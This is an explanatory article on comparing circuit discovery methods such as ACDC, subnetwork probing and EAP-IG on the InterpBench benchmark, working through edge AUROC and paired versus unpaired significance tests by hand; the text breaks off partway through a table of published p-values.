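# Significance testing for close comparisons of circuit discovery methods on benchmarks with known circuits

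## What is measured when circuit discovery methods are compared on models with known circuits?

Circuit discovery is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of what algorithms trained neural networks run. A circuit discovery method takes a network and a task, such as completing a sentence with the right name, and returns the components and connections that carry out the task. Finding out which method works best requires networks whose circuits are already known. *INTERPBENCH* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) introduces a collection of these networks and tests five methods on 16 of them, giving each method one score per network.

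The better methods score close together, and 16 networks is a small sample. If one method averages 0.93 and another 0.91, luck in the choice of networks might explain the whole gap. Significance tests can check this, but they use only a table of scores, so it helps to know first what went into those scores.

### The network as a graph

The networks are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer passes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions in the sequence, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each position separately. Heads and MLPs read from a shared running total, the residual stream, and add their output back to it. A component can therefore read the output of any earlier component, even one many layers below.

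This makes it natural to draw the network as a graph. The nodes are the heads, the MLP layers, the input and the output. An edge runs from one node to a later node that reads its output. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that interpretability researchers have studied more than most. A circuit is a subset of these nodes and edges, usually a small one, that carries out a particular task.

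Researchers test whether an edge matters by changing what it carries. In an example from Hanna and colleagues, a model should continue the prompt "The keys on the cabinet" with "are", and the corrupted prompt "The key on the cabinet" with "is". Researchers run the model on both prompts, then run it on the first again, replacing one edge's value with its value from the corrupted prompt. If the model's output shifts towards "is", that edge was carrying information about the number of keys. This swap is called activation patching, and all five methods below either perform or approximate it.

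### How the five methods score edges

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which performs the swaps one at a time. ACDC starts from the full graph and works backwards from the output. At each edge, it patches in the corrupted activation and measures how much further the model's output moves from the original, using the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If the increase is smaller than a threshold, it permanently deletes the edge and continues with the smaller graph. One run gives only a yes or no for each edge, so Gupta and colleagues vary the threshold to rank the edges, placing those that survive a higher threshold above those deleted at a lower one.

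Subnetwork probing considers all the components at once. *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (Cao, Sanh and Rush, 2021) introduced it to study what linguistic information a model holds. The original method attaches a mask of numbers between 0 (off) and 1 (on) to a network and trains the mask by gradient descent, with a penalty for every part left on. Conmy and colleagues adapted it for circuit discovery by removing the classifier used for probing, training the mask to keep the model's output close to the original, and letting "off" mean a corrupted activation instead of a zero. The strength of the penalty controls how much of the model is kept, as the threshold does in ACDC. In the node version (Node SP), each head or MLP layer has one mask value, so the method does not evaluate edges individually. Gupta and colleagues count an edge as part of the circuit when the components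 at both ends are in it.

Edgewise subnetwork probing (Edge SP) learns a mask value for every edge, so it can keep one connection into a head and drop another into the same head, which the node version cannot do.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) avoids doing the swaps at all. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimate the effect of each swap from the slope of the loss, which is the number that says how badly the model does on the task:

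$$\text{score}(e) = (e_{\text{corrupted}} - e_{\text{clean}})^{\top}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial e_{\text{clean}}}$$

The score is the change in what the edge carries, multiplied by how steeply the loss responds to such a change. Two forward passes and one backward pass give these numbers for every edge, whereas activation patching needs a separate forward pass for each one. Edges are ranked by the absolute value of their scores. The scores can be badly inaccurate because they rely on the slope of the loss at one point, and that slope can change as the edge's value changes. On a task of completing Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the estimates and the true effects of patching (R² = 0.27).

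EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) corrects for that. Suppose an edge carries a single number, 0 on the clean prompt and 1 on the corrupted one, and the loss is the square of that number. Patching the edge raises the loss from 0 to 1, but the slope at 0 is zero, so EAP scores the edge 0 and ranks it last. EAP-IG averages the slope over several points between the two prompts. With five points, at 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, the average slope is 0.8, and with ten points it is 0.9, close to the true change of 1.

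However, the name EAP-IG covers two methods, so two papers that report results for EAP-IG may have used different algorithms. Hanna and colleagues blend the two prompts at the input of the network. A variant by other researchers, which is the one Gupta and colleagues cite, blends the activations inside the network. For *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) ran both on one model with a known circuit. The input version scored 0.71 and the activation version scored 0.81, where 1 is perfect.

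Other settings differ between methods. On classification tasks, for example, Gupta and colleagues ran ACDC and both kinds of subnetwork probing with the KL divergence, but ran EAP and EAP-IG with the cross-entropy loss. EAP could not have used the KL divergence, which is at its minimum when the model is unmodified, so all its gradients there are zero. A comparison that finds ACDC beats EAP has therefore tested each algorithm together with its settings.

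### Where the right answer comes from

Early comparisons judged methods against circuits that people had found by hand in ordinary language models. The most commonly used is the circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small. The model reads a sentence that first mentions Mary and John and then breaks off at "John gave a bottle of milk to", and it should continue with "Mary". A team of researchers used many patching experiments to trace how the model does this, and later papers treated their diagram as the correct answer.

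Published circuits are an unreliable ground truth. Conmy and colleagues, who used them to evaluate methods, warned that they probably include edges that do nothing and miss edges that matter. Edge counts also differ between papers. Conmy and colleagues count 1,041 edges in the IOI circuit, while Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) count 963 in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*. Gupta and colleagues swapped the activations of each node in GPT-2 small on 10,000 IOI sentences and recorded how often the answer changed. Some nodes outside the published circuit had a larger effect than some nodes inside it. The most extreme case was the first MLP layer. Swapping its activations changed the answer 99.9% of the time, but the published circuit omits it because the original study never examined it. A method that correctly included that layer's edges would therefore score lower.

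A model may also have more than one correct circuit for a task. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, 2026) ran ACDC on a simple copying task in five language models, three times under each of five conditions, and got 75 circuits. Repeated runs under the same condition returned different sets of edges that did the same job. If several circuits work equally well, a method that returns one of them looks wrong whenever the benchmark's known circuit is a different one.

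Instead of dissecting a trained network, researchers can build one from a program, so that its circuit is known in advance. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations match what transformers can do. For example, one program computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. On the input "a x b x" it returns 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5. Tracr first traces the program into a graph of operations and works out which values each operation can produce. It then translates each operation into a model component. Checking whether a token is an x uses only that token's position, so this step becomes an MLP layer. Averaging the results over the tokens so far moves information between positions, so this step becomes an attention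 head. Finally, Tracr arranges the components into layers, reserves a separate slot in the residual stream for each variable, and writes out the weight matrices. The compiled model for this example has four layers, alternating attention and MLP, and the first and last do nothing.

Compiled transformers are very different from trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are exactly zero, and each variable has its own subspace, whereas trained networks tend to represent many variables in the same space. A discovery method might therefore do very well on a compiled transformer for reasons unrelated to how it would perform on a trained one.

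### How InterpBench trains a circuit into a network

Gupta and colleagues use the compiled transformer as a teacher for an ordinary transformer with more attention heads (up to four per layer), in a procedure they call strict interchange intervention training. They match each working part of the compiled model with a part in the same layer of the new one, and give the remaining heads no role. They then train the new model so that each matched part is forced to do the same work as its counterpart in the compiled model.

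In the fraction-of-x program, for example, both models receive the input "a x b x", but the compiled model's MLP layer is given the activations it had on a second input, "x x x x". The compiled model then computes as if every token were an x and returns 1, 1, 1, 1. The new model is trained to return 1, 1, 1, 1 as well when its corresponding layer receives the same transplant. This is interchange intervention training, an older technique. It never intervenes on the heads without a role, so they can take over part of the computation. The strict version also transplants activations into those heads and trains the model to keep its output at the correct 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5. A third training term rewards correct answers when there is no transplant.

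When Gupta and colleagues trained models without the strict part of the training, nodes outside the intended circuit clearly affected the output. With it, swapping the activations of an outside node had no measurable effect in 12 of the 16 models. The largest effect was in the model for the fraction-of-x program, where swapping an outside node changed the answer 9% of the time. The weights of the new models also resemble those of normally trained transformers far more than Tracr's do. The circuits in these models are known in a fairly strong sense, but some doubt remains about individual edges, because the training works on whole nodes and, as Geng and colleagues point out, InterpBench's own evaluator does too.

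In the third version of the paper (earlier versions give other counts), InterpBench contains 86 benchmark models. The circuits for 85 of them come from programs compiled with Tracr, and the remaining model implements a simplified IOI circuit. The published comparison of the five methods used only 16 models, all from Tracr programs. Fourteen of these perform classification tasks, such as labelling each token as rare, common or frequent, and two output numbers. The other 69 Tracr-based models were added after the comparison, 59 of them from an existing collection of programs called TracrBench. The task of removing consecutive duplicates from a sequence appears in both the 16 and the 69.

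The 16 models remain a standard test set. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests a new method on them and on the IOI model, and its results show how close these comparisons can be. The new method averaged 3.16 wrong edges per model, and EAP-IG averaged 2.98. The two methods had identical results on 11 of the 16 models and differed by at most one edge on the other five. Yin and colleagues call the comparison descriptive and run no significance test.

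### An edge AUROC worked by hand

Counting wrong edges requires choosing how many edges to keep. Gupta and colleagues avoid this choice by scoring the whole ranking. They use the edge AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a method scores a random circuit edge above a random non-circuit edge. Guessing gives 0.5 on average and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Here is a network small enough to check with a pencil. It has an input, two attention heads A and B in the same layer, an MLP layer M above them, and an output. Leaving out the direct path from input to output, there are eight edges. The known circuit runs from the input through A and then M to the output, so three edges belong to it and five do not. Suppose a method gives these scores:

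| Edge | In the known circuit? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| M → output | yes | 0.90 |
| A → M | yes | 0.70 |
| A → output | no | 0.60 |
| input → M | no | 0.40 |
| input → A | yes | 0.30 |
| input → B | no | 0.20 |
| B → output | no | 0.10 |
| B → M | no | 0.05 |

Three circuit edges and five others make 15 pairs. The edge from M to the output outscores all five non-circuit edges, and so does the edge from A to M. The edge from the input to A outscores only three. That makes 13 pairs in the right order out of 15, for an edge AUROC of 0.87. (A tie would count as half a pair.)

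The name comes from a second way to compute the same number, as the area under a curve. After each edge in the list, the curve plots the share of circuit edges collected so far against the share of non-circuit edges collected so far. It rises to 2/3 over the first two edges, moves sideways to 2/5 over the next two, rises to 1 at the fifth, and stays at that height for the rest. The area under it is 2/5 × 2/3 + 3/5 × 1, which is again 13/15. ACDC and subnetwork probing need this second method because they return a separate circuit at each setting instead of one score per edge. Conmy and colleagues, who scored methods this way before InterpBench existed, kept the best points on the curve and joined them pessimistically, so the area for these methods depends slightly on how the points are joined.

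In the eight-edge graph, swapping two neighbours in the ranking, one a circuit edge and one not, changes the score by 1/15, or about 0.07. Scores on benchmark models with small circuits therefore change in jumps. The measure depends only on the order of the edges, so multiplying every edge score by ten has no effect. A method that scores only nodes is at a disadvantage. Even if Node SP correctly kept A and M and dropped B, it would wrongly include the edges from A to the output and from the input to M, because both ends of each edge are kept. It could not score above 0.8 on this graph.

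Chance can also shift scores noticeably on a single model. When Mueller and colleagues gave random scores to the edges of their IOI model, the edge AUROC was 0.44, although the expected value for random scores is 0.5. A gap of 0.06 between two real methods on one model is no larger than this deviation.

### What a significance test receives

Repeating the calculation for every method on every benchmark model gives a table with one row per model and one column per method. The numbers below are invented. Gupta and colleagues published boxplots rather than individual scores, but their data have the same form, with 16 rows.

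| Benchmark model | ACDC | Node SP | Edge SP | EAP | EAP-IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| 6 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.85 |

The significance test uses only six rows of results, not the graphs, circuits or thousands of edge scores behind them. It cannot detect whether the known circuits used as the reference are correct.

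ACDC scores higher than EAP-IG on five of the six models, but EAP-IG has the higher average, 0.915 against 0.912, because ACDC does so badly on model 4. So the table does not settle which method is ahead on these models, let alone whether it would stay ahead on six others.

A significance test starts from an assumption called the null hypothesis, which here is that neither method tends to score higher than the other. (Gupta and colleagues' null hypothesis is that the two methods have the same distribution of scores.) The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true.

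A rough test counts wins and ignores the size of the gaps. If neither method tends to score higher, each benchmark model is like a fair coin toss. Six tosses have 64 possible outcomes. Seven of them contain five or more wins for ACDC, and another seven contain five or more wins for EAP-IG, which also count because nobody knew in advance which method would lead. The p-value is 14/64, or 0.22, meaning that two equally good methods would split the wins 5–1 or 6–0 more than one time in five. If ACDC had won all six, the p-value would have been 2/64, or 0.03.

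Whether a p-value of 0.03 is small enough to count as significant depends on the significance level, a cut-off that the researcher picks beforehand. Gupta and colleagues use 0.05, the conventional choice. A false positive is a significant result when the null hypothesis is true. With a cut-off of 0.05, a sound test gives a false positive in at most about 5 of every 100 comparisons between equal methods.

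A p-value of 0.03 does not mean there is a 3% chance that the methods are equally good, because the p-value is calculated by assuming that they are. Suppose researchers run 100 comparisons with a significance threshold of 0.05. The methods are truly equal in 80 of them, and in the other 20 there is a real difference that the test detects half the time. The test will flag about 4 of the 80 and 10 of the 20, so about 4 of the 14 significant results, or 29%, are false positives. That percentage depends on the proportion of comparisons in which the methods are truly equal, and a p-value contains no information about that proportion.

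A p-value also doesn't measure how much better one method is. A lead of 0.001 on all 86 benchmark models would have a tiny p-value but no practical importance. A p-value of 0.22 is not evidence that ACDC and EAP-IG are equally good, because a test on six models could easily miss a real difference. Treating a high p-value as evidence of equality is the most tempting mistake when scores are close, and Gupta and colleagues make it when they conclude from a p-value above 0.05 that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC.

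## How does a paired test work, and why does pairing matter?

Some benchmark models are hard for every method, and others are easy for every method. The table below, again with invented scores, compares two methods on eight models. Both score low on models 2 and 5 and high on models 1 and 4.

| Benchmark model | Method A | Method B | Difference (A − B) | Rank of the difference, ignoring its sign |
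|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.95 | +0.02 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.57 | +0.08 | 7 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.92 | −0.04 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.94 | +0.05 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.64 | +0.07 | 6 |
| 6 | 0.93 | 0.90 | +0.03 | 2 |
| 7 | 0.82 | 0.69 | +0.13 | 8 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.79 | +0.06 | 5 |

Method A averages 0.85 and method B 0.80. This lead of 0.05 is small compared with the range of each method's scores, which is more than 0.3. Most of that range comes from the models and affects both methods alike. A paired test removes this shared variation by using only the column of differences.

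### What the subtraction removes

Suppose each score has two parts: how easy the benchmark model is, and how well this particular method suits it. The first part is the same number for both methods, so it cancels when B's score is subtracted from A's. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), a paper on comparing language models that answer the same questions, gives the general formula:

$$\operatorname{Var}(A-B) = \operatorname{Var}(A) + \operatorname{Var}(B) - 2\operatorname{Cov}(A,B)$$

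The variance measures how widely scores spread around their average. The covariance is positive when the two methods tend to do well on the same models and badly on the same models. In the table, the variances are 0.01454 for A and 0.02246 for B, and the covariance is 0.01727. The variance of the differences is therefore 0.01454 + 0.02246 − 2 × 0.01727 = 0.00246. If the scores had been unrelated, it would have been 0.01454 + 0.02246 = 0.03700, which is 15 times as large.

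The standard error measures how far an average typically is from its long-run value. For the lead of 0.05, it is 0.018 with pairing and 0.068 without. If each method ran on its own separate set of models, the experiment would need about 120 models per method to be as precise as the paired test on these eight.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calls this a "free" reduction in variance because it takes no extra data. The size of the reduction depends on how strongly the paired scores are correlated. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) measured the reduction for image models tested on the same pictures before and after a distortion. For digital corruptions, the paired variance was about a third of the unpaired variance, which reduces the standard error by about 40%. For the most extreme distortions, pairing reduced the variance by almost nothing.

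Boxplots of two methods' scores show each method's variance but not their covariance, so the boxes can overlap almost completely even when one method scores better on every model. For this reason, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommends reporting the correlation between the two sets of scores, along with the average difference and its standard error.

Pairing can also increase the variance. If method A did well where method B failed, the covariance would be negative and the differences would vary more than if the scores were unrelated. The paired test would still be the right one, because an unpaired test would understate the uncertainty about the average lead.

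### The signed-rank test by hand

Frank Wilcoxon introduced the signed-rank test in *Individual Comparisons by Ranking Methods* (1945). It ranks the differences from smallest to largest, ignoring their signs, then adds up the ranks of the wins and losses separately. In the table, the smallest difference, 0.02 on model 1, gets rank 1, and the largest, 0.13 on model 7, gets rank 8. Method A's only loss, on model 3, has rank 3, so the losses sum to 3 and the wins to 33.

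Is 3 surprisingly low? Under the null hypothesis, the labels A and B are interchangeable, so each difference is as likely to be negative as positive. With eight differences there are 2⁸ = 256 equally likely patterns of plus and minus signs. Five of them give a loss total of 3 or less:

- no losses at all (total 0)
- one loss, at rank 1 (total 1)
- one loss, at rank 2 (total 2)
- one loss, at rank 3 (total 3, the observed result)
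- two losses, at ranks 1 and 2 (total 3)

Another five patterns are just as extreme in favour of method B, so the p-value is 10/256, or 0.039. It is exact because the calculation uses no bell curve or other approximation.

The ranks limit the influence of any one model. If method A had won on model 7 by 0.30 instead of 0.13, that result would still have rank 8 and the p-value would still be 0.039. A very large loss on model 7 would matter more than a small loss on model 1, but only by the difference between rank 8 and rank 1.

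### The same scores without pairing

Wilcoxon's paper also proposed a test for two independent groups. Noether (1992), in *Introduction to Wilcoxon (1945) Individual Comparisons by Ranking Methods*, calls the paper an "unpretentious little paper" whose two techniques became central to a new branch of statistics. The second technique is equivalent to the Mann-Whitney test, so "the Wilcoxon test" in a methods section can mean either the paired or the unpaired test. Gupta and colleagues report using the Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney U-test, which is unpaired.

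The Mann-Whitney test compares every score of method A with every score of method B, including scores from different benchmark models. On the invented table that makes 8 × 8 = 64 comparisons, and A is higher in 39 of them. If the method labels were arbitrary, A would be higher in 32 on average. Of the 12,870 ways to divide the sixteen scores into two groups of eight, 6,504 give a count at least as far from 32 as 39 is, so the p-value is 6,504 / 12,870, or about 0.51.

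The same sixteen scores give a p-value of 0.039 with pairing and 0.51 without it. Most of the 64 comparisons in the unpaired test are between scores on different models, such as A's 0.65 on model 2 and B's 0.94 on model 4, where the gap mainly reflects that model 2 is harder. Shuffling method B's scores among the eight models would leave the count at 39 and the unpaired p-value at 0.51, but it would change the signed-rank result.

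According to the documentation of SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, its Mann-Whitney function is for independent samples, and users with paired data should use the signed-rank function. If paired scores are positively correlated, the Mann-Whitney function gives p-values that are too large. Researchers then get fewer false positives than the 5% they allowed for, but they miss many real differences. Using the wrong test is therefore not a strong reason to dismiss a significant result, but it makes a non-significant result weak evidence that the methods perform equally well.

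### Three other paired tests

The sign test counts wins, as we did earlier for the six invented models. Method A wins on seven of the eight models here. Nine of the 256 patterns have seven or more wins for A, and nine have seven or more for B, so the p-value is 18/256, or 0.070. The null hypothesis is that the median difference is zero, so each method wins on half the models in the long run. The test assumes that the models are independent, but it assumes nothing about the shape of the differences.

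The sign-flip permutation test uses the same 256 patterns as the signed-rank test, but with the actual differences instead of their ranks. It computes the average difference for each pattern. Method A's losses add up to 0.04, and only four patterns have losses of 0.04 or less. The fifth pattern listed above, with losses on the two smallest differences, no longer counts because 0.02 and 0.03 add up to 0.05. The p-value is 8/256, or 0.031.

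The paired t-test divides the average difference by its standard error:

$$t = \frac{\bar d}{s_d/\sqrt{n}} = \frac{0.050}{0.0496/\sqrt{8}} = 2.85$$

Here $\bar d$ is the mean paired difference, $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences, and $n$ is the number of benchmark models. Comparing 2.85 with the t distribution for eight observations gives a p-value of 0.025. The null hypothesis is that the mean difference is zero, and the calculation assumes that the average of the differences roughly follows a bell curve.

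Real data can show further differences between these tests. SciPy's documentation illustrates the signed-rank test with Charles Darwin's data on height differences within 15 pairs of corn plants. In each pair, one plant came from cross-fertilisation and the other from self-fertilisation. The cross-fertilised plant was taller in 13 pairs, but the self-fertilised plant was taller by a large margin in the other two.

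| Test | Null hypothesis | Main assumption about the differences | p, invented table | p, corn plants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign test | Median difference is zero | None about shape | 0.070 | 0.007 |
| Signed-rank test | Differences are symmetric around zero | Symmetry | 0.039 | 0.041 |
| Sign-flip test on the mean | Differences are symmetric around zero | Symmetry | 0.031 | 0.053 |
| Paired t-test | Mean difference is zero | Their average is roughly normal | 0.025 | 0.0497 |

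The sign test has the highest p-value on the invented table and by far the lowest on the corn plants. On the invented table the single loss is fairly small, so tests that use the sizes of the differences find stronger evidence than the sign test. On the corn plants the two losses are large, but the sign test ignores their size. With a cut-off of 0.05, a researcher who tried all four tests and reported the best one could call the result significant on either data set, so researchers need to choose the test before they see the results.

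### When the tests disagree about the winner

A worse disagreement appears in the six invented rows used earlier, where ACDC beat EAP-IG on five models by 0.01 to 0.03 and lost on the sixth by 0.12. The sign test and the signed-rank test both lean towards ACDC, with p-values of 0.22 and 0.44, but the average difference leans very slightly towards EAP-IG. The sign-flip test gives a p-value of exactly 1 because the 0.12 is larger than the other five differences combined, so every choice of signs gives an average at least as far from zero as the observed one.

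None of these results is significant, but with more models they could be, and in opposite directions. Researchers have argued about which test to use in that case. Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, recommends the signed-rank test for comparing two machine learning algorithms. The t-test relies on an average, which outliers distort, and below about 30 data sets it needs normally distributed differences, which nobody can verify with so few. Demšar also prefers an algorithm that does well on as many problems as possible to one whose average benefits from an exceptional result on a single problem.

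*Stop Using the Wilcoxon Test* (Urbano, 2026) argues the reverse for search engine evaluation. The t-test requires only that the average of the differences be close to normally distributed, which becomes a better approximation as the sample grows. The signed-rank test requires the differences themselves to be symmetric, and a larger sample does not make them symmetric. *Time for a change* (2016), a tutorial on comparing classifiers, also warns that the signed-rank test is miscalibrated when the differences are not symmetric, and that passing a test for symmetry does not prove symmetry.

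Suppose circuit discovery method A beats method B by about 0.01 on 90% of benchmark models and loses by 0.09 on the other 10%, so the long-run mean difference is zero. In a random sample of 16 models, the signed-rank test gives a significant result in A's favour whenever the sample contains at most one of A's large losses, which happens 51% of the time. The paired t-test also gives a significant result too often, about 19% of the time, almost always because the sample contains no large losses. With 86 models, the t-test's rate falls to about 7%, close to the intended 5%, but the signed-rank test gives a significant result in A's favour almost every time.

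Whether those signed-rank results are errors depends on the null hypothesis. They are false positives if the claim is that A has the higher mean. But the signed-rank test's null hypothesis is that the two methods are interchangeable, which would by itself make the differences symmetric. That hypothesis is false here, because A wins on nine models out of ten. Urbano's objection is decisive against using a signed-rank test to claim that one method has a higher average, but it has less force against a claim about which method usually wins.

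Differences in edge AUROC are likely to be skewed, because scores cannot exceed 1 and a method that usually scores close to 1 can score much lower on one difficult model. A report of the signed-rank test on such scores should therefore include the mean difference. If the test and the mean favor different methods, it is more important for the reader to know about the large drop than about either p-value.

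### Zero differences and ties

The signed-rank procedure assumes that no difference is zero and that no two differences have the same size. Benchmarks with known circuits often break both assumptions. Edge AUROC can take only a limited set of values on a small graph, and two good methods can both score a perfect 1.0. In the comparison by Yin and colleagues, the new method and EAP-IG had identical results on 11 of 16 models. Rounding can create more zeros and ties, and Demšar advises against rounding differences to one or two decimals before testing.

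Differences of equal size are usually each given the average of the ranks they would occupy. In the comparison of ACDC with EAP-IG, the differences are +0.02, +0.01, +0.02, −0.12, +0.02 and +0.03. The three differences of 0.02 would occupy ranks 2, 3 and 4, so each gets rank 3.

Zero differences are harder to handle because they have no sign, and there are three common treatments. Wilcoxon drops them and tests the remaining differences. Pratt (1959) ranks them with the other differences and then drops them, so the remaining differences keep their higher ranks. Demšar splits the ranks of the zeros evenly between the two methods, reasoning that a zero difference supports the null hypothesis and should not be discarded.

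Pratt had found that dropping zeros can produce a paradox. For example, if the thirteen differences are 0, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 11, 14, 15, 17 and −18, dropping the zero gives a two-sided p-value of 0.034 in favour of the first method. Lowering every difference by 0.5 makes the results less favourable to that method, yet the p-value falls to 0.027 because the zero becomes a small loss and stays in the test. Pratt's treatment avoids this. The two treatments usually differ little in practice, and according to *Differentially Private Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing* (2019), either can be slightly more powerful, depending on the kind of effect.

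Demšar's worked example shows how much the treatment of ties can matter. It compares a decision-tree algorithm with a tuned version of itself on 14 data sets, and the tuned version wins ten, loses two and ties two. The signed-rank test gives a p-value between 0.007 and 0.009 under all three treatments, but the sign test gives 0.039 if the ties are dropped (ten wins out of twelve) and 0.057 if they are split (eleven out of fourteen). Demšar reports the second sign-test result as significant at 0.05, using a table of critical values that is labelled two-tailed but whose values fit a one-tailed test. Anyone who copies those values for a two-tailed test will declare significance too easily.

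When most differences are zero, dropping them limits the test to the models on which the methods' results differ. For Yin and colleagues' results, that would leave five benchmark models, and even if one method won on all five, the p-value would be 2/32, or 0.06. The eleven ties would not affect the p-value, although they are the best evidence in the data that the methods are close.

Ties and zeros change the set of totals that the sign patterns can produce, so the standard exact distribution no longer applies. A program can either list all the patterns again for the data at hand or use a normal approximation, which replaces the exact distribution with a bell curve. By default, SciPy currently drops zeros and computes exact p-values for up to 50 differences if there are no ties or zeros. If there are any, it lists every pattern for up to 13 differences and uses the normal approximation beyond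 that, so a comparison on sixteen benchmark models with a single tie gets an approximate p-value. In an earlier version, zeros triggered the approximation at any sample size, so different versions of SciPy can give different p-values for the same scores.

For the corn plants, which have no ties, the approximate p-value of 0.0409 is close to the exact value of 0.0413. For the six differences between ACDC and EAP-IG, the approximation is poor, giving 0.34 instead of 0.44. Sixteen models have only 65,536 sign patterns, which a laptop can list in moments, so there is little reason to approximate. SciPy's permutation function lists them all if the user sets the number of resamples to at least 65,536. By default, it uses 9,999 random patterns.

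The Mann-Whitney test has the same problem. By default, SciPy computes it exactly only when one group has eight scores or fewer and there are no ties, so a comparison of 16 scores with 16 gets the normal approximation. *On integer partitions and the Wilcoxon rank-sum statistic* (2024) notes that R and JMP also switch to the approximation when there are ties, even in small samples. However, the R package coin can do the exact calculation.

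Floating-point error can also break ties. A computer subtracting 0.775 from 0.825 may get a number that differs from 0.05 in the seventeenth decimal place, and the test then ranks two equal differences as unequal. In a four-pair example from SciPy's documentation, this changes the p-value from 0.50 to 0.56. Rounding the differences (to six decimals, say) before passing them to the test fixes the problem.

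### Effect sizes for paired scores

Unlike a p-value, an effect size measures how large a lead is. The mean paired difference is the most useful effect size for these benchmarks because it is in the same units as the scores. For the invented table it is 0.05, with a 95% confidence interval from the t distribution of 0.009 to 0.091, so Method A's advantage could be anywhere from almost negligible to nearly a tenth of the scale.

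The Hodges-Lehmann estimate is a more robust alternative that goes with the signed-rank test. It is the median of the averages of every pair of differences, including each difference paired with itself. Eight differences give 36 averages, with a median of 0.05. The interval that matches the signed-rank test runs from 0.005 to 0.095. If any amount in this interval were subtracted from all of A's scores, the test would no longer find a significant difference. MedCalc's *Mann-Whitney test (independent samples)* describes an unpaired version, the median of all the differences between one group's scores and the other's. That gives 0.035 here, because it again mixes scores from different benchmark models.

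The matched-pairs rank-biserial correlation expresses the signed-rank result on a scale from −1 to 1. It is the rank total of the wins minus the rank total of the losses, divided by the sum of all the ranks. For the invented table, that is (33 − 3)/36, or 0.83. A value of 1 means that method A won on every model, whether by 0.1 or by 0.0001. The standardised difference (d) is the mean difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences, here 0.050/0.0496, or about 1.0. A mean lead of 0.001 would give the same value if the standard deviation were also 0.001. Neither number measures the size of the lead in AUROC units, so neither can replace the mean difference.

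Gupta and colleagues report A12, which does not use the pairing. It developed from a measure that McGraw and Wong proposed in 1992, the chance that a random member of one group scores higher than a random member of the other. Ruscio and Gera (2013) note that McGraw and Wong assumed normal distributions with equal variances when calculating it. Vargha and Delaney (2000), in *A Critique and Improvement of the CL Common Language Effect Size Statistics*, generalised it to any scores that can be ranked. A12 is calculated from the Mann-Whitney count in the same way as edge AUROC, with the two methods' scores in place of those of circuit and non-circuit edges. In the invented table, A12 is 39/64, or 0.61.

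*Effect sizes for nonparametric tests*, by Fiel Peres, lists 0.56 as a small effect on this measure, 0.64 as medium and 0.71 as large. A value of 0.61 is therefore a small effect, even though method A won on seven of the eight models. Vargha and Delaney's paper also covers correlated samples. The simplest paired counterpart of the measure is the share of models on which A wins, here 0.875.

Paired and unpaired measures can differ even more than this. Suppose method A scores 0.001 higher than method B on each of a benchmark's 16 models, and each method's scores on any two models differ by more than 0.001. A wins every paired comparison, but A12 is only 17/32, or about 0.53. Adding more models would bring A12 closer to 0.5, its value when there is no difference between the methods.

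## What did the significance tests on InterpBench show?

Gupta and colleagues compared every pair of the five methods on their 16 benchmark models, and eight of the ten differences were significant. They report using an unpaired test, but the published p-values fit a paired one. Three of the eight lose significance when recalculated with an unpaired test.

### The ten comparisons

Before InterpBench, it was unclear whether ACDC or subnetwork probing was better, because the two had scored about the same when Conmy and colleagues compared them on a handful of tasks. Gupta and colleagues repeated the comparison on models with known circuits and also tested Edge SP, EAP and EAP-IG.

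Each method got one edge AUROC score per benchmark model, for a total of 80 scores. The researchers trained the masks for both kinds of subnetwork probing for 3,000 epochs, and EAP-IG averaged the gradient over ten points.

Gupta and colleagues merge each attention head's query, key and value nodes before scoring, which makes exact ties between methods more likely because it leaves fewer edges to rank and so fewer possible scores. They merge the nodes because the methods treat the three separately, but training controls only whole heads. A trained head may do its job through any of the three, so there is no known answer for the separate nodes. After merging, if a method selects a head's query, the whole head counts as selected. On the models' download page, Gupta and colleagues warn other researchers to take the same care.

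These are the published results. An A12 above 0.5 favours the method named first, and an A12 below 0.5 favours the other.

| Comparison | p-value | A12 |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC and Node SP | 0.000427 | 0.742 |
| ACDC and Edge SP | 0.028417 | 0.541 |
| ACDC and EAP | 0.000061 | 0.910 |
| ACDC and EAP-IG | 0.099481 | 0.555 |
| Node SP and Edge SP | 0.015503 | 0.355 |
| Node SP and EAP | 0.000153 | 0.844 |
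| Node SP and EAP-IG | 0.000979 | 0.316 |
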